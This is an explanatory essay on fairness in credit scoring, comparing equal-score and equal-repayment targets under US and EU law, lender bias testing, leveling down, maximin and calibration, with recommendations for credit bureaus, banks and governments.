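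The new limits do not apply to programs run by nonprofits or authorized by federal, state or local law. But a government that selects borrowers by race must also satisfy the Constitution. In its proposal on federally funded housing programs, HUD argues that the government may use race only if it has a compelling interest and narrowly tailors the measure to that interest. The same test would apply to a city's loan program, and a general wish to equalize average scores would probably not meet it.

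A program for people with short credit histories avoids most of these problems. The CFPB's commentary gives credit inexperience as an example of a need a lender might want to serve. If the program is open to applicants of every race, the lender doesn't need an exception to the ban on racial preferences. The program would reach the members of a disadvantaged group whose scores are least informative, but not those whose scores are low because they missed payments.

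### What lenders test in practice

Before the CFPB dropped the effects test, Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how US lenders check their models for discrimination. Every interviewee from an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team, but the teams' methods varied widely because regulators had never prescribed a measure or a threshold.

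A typical team first rates how much a model could affect customers, then removes any inputs that are protected characteristics or obvious proxies for them. If the model approves or prices loans, the team also tests it for disparate impact. Most lenders don't know their applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Surnames add information that ZIP codes lack. Still, the dispute over VantageScore shows that a method can estimate the score gap well but get differences in repayment wrong.

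The table applies three of the tests to the invented groups A and B, using the approval rates from the first example and the default rates from the three-band example.

| Test | What the lender compares | Groups A and B | Closest fairness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | B's approval rate divided by A's | 35% / 65% = 0.54 | Demographic parity |
| Standardized mean difference | Gap in average scores, divided by the standard deviation | 48 / 62 = 0.77 | Equal scores |
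| Predicted against past defaults | Each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate | Passes at 23.5% for A and 48.6% for B | Calibration, on average |

The standardized mean difference comes closest to the equal-score target. It divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group, so lenders can compare models that use different scales. But the result depends only on averages when the groups differ in other ways, so groups F and G, from the section on measurement, would get a perfect result of zero despite their very different distributions. Lenders also test the output of their own models, so a good result is weak evidence about credit scores in the wider population.

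None of these tests checks whether the repayment gap is closing. The last one comes closest because it uses actual defaults, but it uses the existing gap as a justification. One lawyer's institution considered a model low-risk if the gap between groups in its predictions was no larger than the gap in their past default rates. A model can pass that test every year while group B keeps defaulting twice as often as group A. The past default rates also come only from borrowers the lender approved, so they are subject to the selective labels problem.

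If a model fails, many lenders look for a less discriminatory one that predicts almost as well. Most of the people interviewed said their firms mainly used "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest one that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the original. The second method is much more thorough because the best alternative may need several changes at once.

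The search often fails because the business side of a firm won't accept any loss of accuracy. One vendor described modelers who rejected an alternative with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.49 because the original scored 0.50. This distance measures how well a model's scores separate people who repay from people who default. The vendor also pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 to 5 percent as it ages before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a similar loss would be unacceptable when they choose an alternative model.

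Fear of disparate treatment claims also hampers the search for less discriminatory models. Many lenders don't let the people who build a model see data on race, or even the results of the fairness tests. An engineer described teams who learned that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another institution gave its modelers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could use it, because enough runs would amount to using racial data indirectly. The CFPB's new language on intentional proxies could make such firms even more cautious.

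A less discriminatory model can raise approval rates and narrow the gap in the lender's own scores, but it changes people's ability to repay only through the loans they then get. Lenders may now search less for such models. The people interviewed said they tested mainly because regulators examined them, not because borrowers sued. If federal examiners stop asking about unequal effects, much of the testing outside mortgages could end well before any court decides what ECOA requires.

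### Separate cutoffs for lower-income neighborhoods

Meursault and colleagues studied a policy that sets different cutoffs by neighborhood income instead of race. They used credit files from 2000 to 2021, excluding people already in default. A neighborhood counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80 percent of the median for its metropolitan area, or for the state outside such areas. This definition follows the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which encourages banks to serve these neighborhoods.

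The researchers built two credit scores, one with a traditional statistical model and one with a newer machine-learning method. They then checked who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over two years. With a single cutoff for everyone, people who went on to pay on time were about 6 percentage points less likely to count as good risks if they lived in a lower-income neighborhood, so a lender would wrongly refuse about 60 more of every 1,000 such people.

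A lower cutoff for those neighborhoods greatly reduced this gap, but it also let in more people who later defaulted. Suppose 70 percent of the people just below the old cutoff would repay. To reach the 60 good borrowers, the lender would need to approve about 86 people, 26 of whom would default. Meursault and colleagues found that a more accurate model reduces this trade-off, so they suggest introducing separate cutoffs and more accurate models together.

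The 6-point gap is a failure of equal opportunity, not a gap in scores or repayment. Separate cutoffs don't change the score or repayment gaps at first, and their later effect depends on what the extra loans do to borrowers. Targeting neighborhoods is also an imprecise way to reach a racial group. If 40 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A lived in lower-income neighborhoods, approving an extra 10 percent of the residents there would raise B's approval rate by 4 points and A's by 2, so the gap in approval rates would narrow by only 2 points.

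The policy may not be legal either. Meursault and colleagues wrote in 2022 that its legality was unclear, because regulators typically treat a person's location as a proxy for race. The 2026 rule may help a lender whose actual aim is to serve poorer neighborhoods, since using a proxy now violates ECOA only if it is intentional. The rule offers much less reassurance to a lender that adopts the same cutoffs to meet a racial target. A mortgage lender would also have to consider claims under the Fair Housing Act.

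### Credit scoring under EU law

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which places extra duties on the companies that develop and use them. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. It emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs. Credit scoring is an example, because a refusal can leave a person with a thinner credit file the next time they apply.

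The Act limits neither the score gap nor the repayment gap. But it makes both easier to measure than they are for most US lenders, because it lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that a 2026 amendment extended this permission. Developers still have to obtain the data, which may be difficult in countries that rarely record ethnicity.

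EU law still has a rule close to the effects test that the CFPB dropped. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers services offered to the public, prohibits neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage unless they are an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. It also allows member states to adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, so a European policy maker may have more room for a program aimed at one group.

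The AI Act's duties for credit scoring do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for creditworthiness assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which generally become subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly. A lender that keeps an old scoring model could therefore avoid the duties for years.

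## Choosing between the two targets

The law lets a policy maker adopt either target, so the choice depends on how each would affect borrowers and lenders. It also depends on whether a gap in credit scores reflects a real difference in ability to repay or an error in measuring it.

### The case for equal scores

The equal-score target is much quicker to check. A credit bureau can compare two groups' scores every month, but a repayment rate takes 18 months to four years to measure. An official with a four-year term might see only one repayment result before leaving office.

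Equal scores could also help people outside lending. In the United States, many landlords check applicants' credit scores, and many insurers use a related score computed from the same credit files. Employers who check credit usually get a report without a score, so the records in the file matter more to them. Closing the score gap would probably help most with renting and least with hiring.

Renting also raises a moral argument that has little to do with how well scores predict. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, imagine a program that sends out rescue drones after a flood. To save as many people as possible, it sends most of the drones to the crowded city and few to the suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city, so its members are ten times more likely to be rescued. They argue that fairness calls for more equal chances, even if nobody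 has wronged the suburban group, because everyone needs rescuing equally. They would balance this against the number of lives saved.

A home is a similar kind of need, so shutting most of a group out of rented housing is objectionable even if low scores accurately predict missed rent. But a government that accepts this argument could simply limit landlords' use of credit scores, which would leave the scores just as informative for lenders.

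The main weakness of the equal-score target is that an institution can meet it on paper, by rewriting scores or deleting records. The people whose scores rise may then get loans they can't repay.

### The case for equal repayment

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) distinguishes two mistakes that harm applicants. When a lender wrongly refuses people, they lose a chance to improve their position. People who get a loan they can't repay end up in debt and find it harder to borrow later. If a lender approves two groups at the same rate but one is less able to repay, that group will suffer the second harm more often.

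*When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) gives illustrative figures for a ten-year mortgage on a house costing 300,000. The borrower ends up with 310,000 after repaying, 160,000 after defaulting and selling the house, and 190,000 if the lender refuses the loan and they rent instead. Defaulting therefore leaves them 30,000 worse off than being refused.

On these figures, the mortgage is worth having on average for anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of repaying. This threshold is sensitive to the cost of default, and would rise to 60 percent if default left the borrower with only 10,000.

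The bank risks much less in this example, because selling the house usually covers the debt. A lender in that position has little financial reason to prevent defaults, so its profits are a poor guide to how borrowers are doing. Repayment rates are a better guide, and for loans without collateral they also show what the lender stands to lose.

The equal-repayment target has serious practical problems, though. It is slow, and nobody can observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. Rateike and colleagues warn that a policy designed only for future fairness can harm people today.

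A lender also has little control over the result. Fadina and Schmidt prove that, in a simplified case, two groups do equally well on average if they have equal repayment rates and the lender makes each kind of error equally often in both. But they add that the lender cannot control whether repayment rates are equal. A bank can change its loan terms, but it can do little about a borrower's unpaid phone bill or where the borrower grew up.

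### Two assumptions about what scores measure

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace many disagreements about fairness to different assumptions about measurement. They separate the qualities a decision maker cares about from the features it can observe. In lending, the quality is a person's real ability to repay, and the observed feature is their credit score. The two assumptions are:

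- **What you see is what you get:** the measured difference between any two people is close to the real difference between them.
- **We're all equal:** the groups have nearly the same distribution of real ability, meaning that the Wasserstein distance between them is below a small tolerance.

Under the first assumption, a decision maker that treats people with similar scores similarly also treats people of similar ability similarly. Forcing the groups' results to match would be unfair, because people with the same ability would get different decisions. (Friedler and colleagues also prove that a yes-or-no decision can't be perfectly fair in this sense, since any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical.)

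Under the second assumption, any sizable score gap must come from measurement error, and equalizing the groups' results removes that error. If the groups actually differ in ability, equalizing their results discriminates against the group with more ability.

Each of Friedler and colleagues' assumptions supports one of the two targets, though they were not writing about these targets. If the groups are equally able to repay, the policy maker should equalize scores. If scores are accurate, a score gap reflects a real difference in ability to repay, and the policy maker should try to raise repayment itself.

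A gap in scores can also be partly real and partly error. Suppose two groups' real repayment rates are 80 and 70 percent, but their scores imply 80 and 60 percent. Leaving the scores alone understates the second group's rate by 10 points, and raising them to match the first group's overstates it by 10 points, so the right correction closes half the gap.

These assumptions are often impossible to test directly. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime. The available data record arrests, and the police may arrest one group more often for the same behavior.

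Lending allows a better test, because creditors eventually see who repays. If scores understated a group's ability to repay, its members would repay more often than other people with the same score. In the US data described earlier, Asian people and recent immigrants do, so there is a case for raising their scores. Black people repay less often than white people with the same score, so the score gap between them can't be explained by scores understating Black people's ability to repay.

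But repayment records can be biased too. Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which women appear less likely than men to repay. One possible reason is that lenders let men pay late without recording it. The records would then exaggerate the difference in repayment between men and women, and correcting them would bring their scores closer together.

Another possible reason is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. In that case the records are accurate, but the circumstances behind them may be unjust. Friedler and colleagues let the assumption of equality cover this case too, by treating the groups *as if* they were equal. Hertweck and colleagues object that this hides an important moral distinction.

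Raising a single parent's credit score corrects an injustice in the records, but it doesn't give that parent more money to make the payments. A policy maker who believes that past injustice caused a real difference in ability to repay therefore has a reason to choose equal repayment over equal scores.

Hertweck and colleagues make a similar point with a medical example. Pollution has unjustly given one group a higher rate of a severe disease, and a treatment exists that causes migraines. If doctors can identify every case, they should treat a larger share of that group. Treating the same share of both groups would mean leaving some sick people untreated or giving healthy people migraines. Similarly, a loan helps people who can repay it and can harm those who can't. But lenders can't identify every case, so some people they refuse still have a fair complaint.

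One could also object that a repayment gap needs no remedy if it results from people's own choices. This objection is more convincing for individuals than for groups. If two groups start with the same potential and one consistently makes worse choices, something outside its members' control has probably influenced them. The evidence on childhood and repayment supports this. Hertweck and colleagues add that not every such influence is unjust, since parents also give their children an advantage by reading them bedtime stories.

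### Leveling down and the worst-off group

Both targets limit a gap between groups, so a policy can meet either one by making the better-off group worse off, as both policies did in the two-band example. Philosophers call this leveling down. The usual objection is that a change that is better for nobody can hardly be an improvement.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that computer scientists often level down without meaning to. They ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that both narrowed gaps partly by worsening results for the better-off group. The size of the gap alone doesn't show this, so a policy maker should publish each group's figures as well.

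Leveling down can also insult the people it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closures in 1971. Black and white residents were then equally without city pools, but the city had shown that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that people who bring discrimination cases usually want to be included in a benefit rather than see it abolished.

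They accept leveling down in some cases, such as when a group has an unjustified hold on something scarce, like college sports funding. If a city has a fixed fund for small business loans, for example, lending less to group A can leave more money for group B. Ability to repay isn't scarce in this way, because more defaults in group A don't make it easier for anyone in group B to repay.

Leveling down can also work as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. A regulator could suspend a credit scoring model until it works equally well for both groups. It is hard to think of a case where making people default would work as a protest.

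One alternative is to ignore the gap and raise the lowest repayment rate as far as possible:

maximize min[Q(A), Q(B)]

This is a version of the maximin principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which accepts inequalities that benefit the worst-off. In the two-band example, if approval rates can't fall as scores rise, B's repayment rate can reach at most 71.9 percent, and only if the lender approves everyone in B.

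The formula doesn't determine what should happen to A, because any rate above 71.9 percent for A gives the same minimum. The policy maker therefore needs a second rule: among the policies that are best for B, choose the one that is best for A. Under this rule, the lender approves everyone, and A's repayment rate is 82.5 percent.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a related approach that requires every group to reach a minimum level. They tested it on income data, using a minimum rate of favorable decisions. As they raised the minimum, the disadvantaged group's rate increased until it matched the other group's, and then both increased together. A lending rule might require that at least 70 percent of each group be able to repay. A minimum is easier to explain than a maximum, but the policy maker has to justify the number, and the rule permits any gap between groups above it.

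Egalitarians have a good reply to the leveling-down objection. Most of them value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that leveling down is better in one respect but worse overall. They also point out that inequality itself can be harmful, because it can make people at the bottom servile or damage their self-respect, and make people at the top arrogant. A lasting repayment gap does further harm by encouraging lenders to treat group membership as a warning sign.

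Maximin can also justify a much larger gap between groups for a tiny gain to the worse-off group. Suppose groups A and B now have repayment rates of 76 and 51 percent. One program would raise them to 77 and 55 percent, and another to 95 and 56 percent. Under maximin, the second program is better because B gains one more point, but an egalitarian could reasonably prefer the first because the gap would be 22 points instead of 39.

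Raising the lowest group's repayment rate is a better main objective than closing the gap between groups. A default harms the borrower regardless of how the other group is doing, and closing the gap by lowering the higher rate does nothing to prevent it. The gap is still worth limiting, or at least publishing, because it shows whether one group is getting most of the benefit.

### Whether calibration is enough

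A lender could argue that it isn't responsible for meeting either target. On this view, its job is to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and it treats groups fairly if its scores are calibrated across them, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same chance of repaying in each group.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has made an influential argument for giving calibration this special status, which *People are not coins* (2022) summarizes. In his example, everyone gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and a program predicts each result from the label. The program seems perfectly fair. But if the people are divided between two rooms and the labels are distributed differently in each, the program can violate 10 of the 11 group fairness criteria that Hedden considers, even if the average label is the same in both rooms. It still satisfies the remaining criterion,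 calibration. Hedden concludes that the other 10 can't be necessary for fairness.

The argument suggests that a scoring company hasn't necessarily done anything wrong when two groups have different scores. Because the argument is about predictions, it doesn't show that a society should be content with unequal groups.

However, a credit score is an estimate based on other people with similar files, whereas a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads. A low score can also lead to a more expensive loan, which makes default more likely, while a coin's label has no effect on how the coin lands. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, researchers who examined Hedden's argument similarly concluded that it does not apply to most machine learning systems in use today.

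Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises a different problem. Everyone belongs to many groups, which casts doubt on the claim, often made by supporters of calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for people in different groups. Among Americans with a credit score of 650, 61 percent of black people fell behind on payments, compared with 43 percent of people whose parents were in the top fifth of incomes. Calibrating the score by race would not show which rate applies to a black person with rich parents.

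Calibrating the score for every possible group isn't a solution either. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor could achieve this, because the people whom the score gets wrong can always be defined as a group. For example, people who default despite a score that implies an 80 percent chance of repayment form a group whose actual repayment rate is zero. Groups can also be defined less artificially, such as by parental income or hometown.

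A calibrated score can also ignore differences between borrowers in the same group. In the three-band example, a lender could give everyone in group B a score of 51.4 percent, the group's average chance of repaying. The score would be calibrated, but if the lender required an 80 percent chance of repayment, it would refuse everyone in B, including the fifth who repay 92 percent of the time. The law forbids using race in this way, but a crude model based on location could have much the same effect.

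*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that miscalibration is unfair only in some cases, so an example from one setting may not carry over to another. Calibration is a reasonable minimum standard for a company that only produces scores, as long as the company also tries to make them accurate. It is not enough for a lender, because the terms a lender sets influence repayment. This argument for calibration doesn't apply to governments, because their job isn't just to predict who will repay.

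### Five questions to ask in order

The following questions first establish whether the equal-score target would achieve anything, and then whether a particular institution should adopt either target.

1. Do the groups' repayment curves coincide? If they do, within a small tolerance, equal scores bring equal repayment, and the policy maker can use the quicker target. If they don't, the policy maker has to measure repayment directly.
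2. Would the intervention move the curve or only the score? Deleting a record raises a score without making anyone better able to pay. It is justified if the group was repaying more often than its scores implied, but it doesn't count as progress toward equal repayment.
3. Who bears the cost of default? If borrowers do, approving people who can't repay harms them, and repayment should come first. If the lender bears most of it, higher scores may lead it to raise prices or stop lending. The case for equal scores is strongest when a default costs both sides little and a refusal costs the applicant a lot.
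4. What can this institution change? An institution with no influence over repayment can meet an equal-repayment target only by luck or by manipulating the figures.
5. Does meeting the target harm anyone? The policy maker should check each group's own results as well as the gap, and also look within groups. When Chile deleted default records, people who had always repaid looked riskier to banks.

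A policy maker who gets a bad answer to the last question should change the policy even if it meets the target.

### A credit bureau, a bank and a government

The table applies these questions to three institutions in a country where, as in the United States, the groups' repayment curves differ.

| Institution | Target | Secondary check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Equal scores for people who are equally likely to repay | Scores of young adults who have always paid on time | The score gap shrinks, but repayment at the same score becomes more unequal |
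| Bank | A higher repayment rate for the group that repays least, on a particular type of loan | Each group's approval rate | The repayment gap shrinks because the bank refuses more people |
| Government | Equal repayment, by raising the lower rate | Each group's own repayment rate | The gap shrinks because the better-off group does worse, or because missed payments go unrecorded |

A credit bureau can change what goes into credit files and how it calculates scores, but it has little influence over whether people pay their bills, so an equal-repayment target would make no sense for it. A full equal-score target would encourage it to rewrite scores. The narrower target in the table is essentially calibration across groups. Since lenders can't use scores based on race, the bureau would have to pursue calibration by collecting more informative records, perhaps including rent payments.

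Accounting fully for the difference in repayment would widen the US score gap between black and white people, so the work might look like a failure at first even if it is succeeding. The bureau should warn the public about this before it starts. Better data should still reduce the disadvantage that young black adults with spotless records face, and the secondary check measures that disadvantage.

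A bank has more influence, because it chooses whom to approve and what to charge. It can look for terms that prevent defaults, such as more flexible payment dates, and offer them to borrowers of every race. Its target should cover only its own loans. The target should aim to raise the lower repayment rate rather than close the gap, because a bank can easily close the gap by lending to fewer people.

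In the first example with groups A and B, the bank approves the high band and half of the middle band, and the repayment gap among its borrowers is 11 percentage points. If it stopped lending to the middle band, the gap would fall to 6 points. But no one would be any more likely to repay, and B's approval rate would fall from 35 to 20 percent, which anyone checking approval rates would see immediately.

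Of the three, only a government can address most of the causes of the repayment gap. It can regulate the cost of credit, support families and fund programs for children, so equal repayment is a reasonable long-term target for it. Because the results could take decades, it also needs an early measure, such as the share of 25-year-olds in each group who are at least 90 days behind on a bill.

The government should set a minimum for each group's repayment rate as well as a limit on the gap. Suppose groups A and B start at 76.5 and 51.4 percent, and a recession reduces A's rate to 60 percent without affecting B's. The gap falls from 25.1 points to 8.6, which would satisfy a tolerance of 10 points, although nobody in B has gained anything. If the government had also set each group's starting rate as its minimum, it would have missed its target because A's rate fell.

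A payment holiday can also narrow the gap on paper, so the government should measure it again once lenders resume reporting missed payments.

Rateike and colleagues recommend involving affected communities in defining long-term targets. This seems especially important for a government, because evidence alone can't determine how large a gap to tolerate or how long people should have to wait for it to close.
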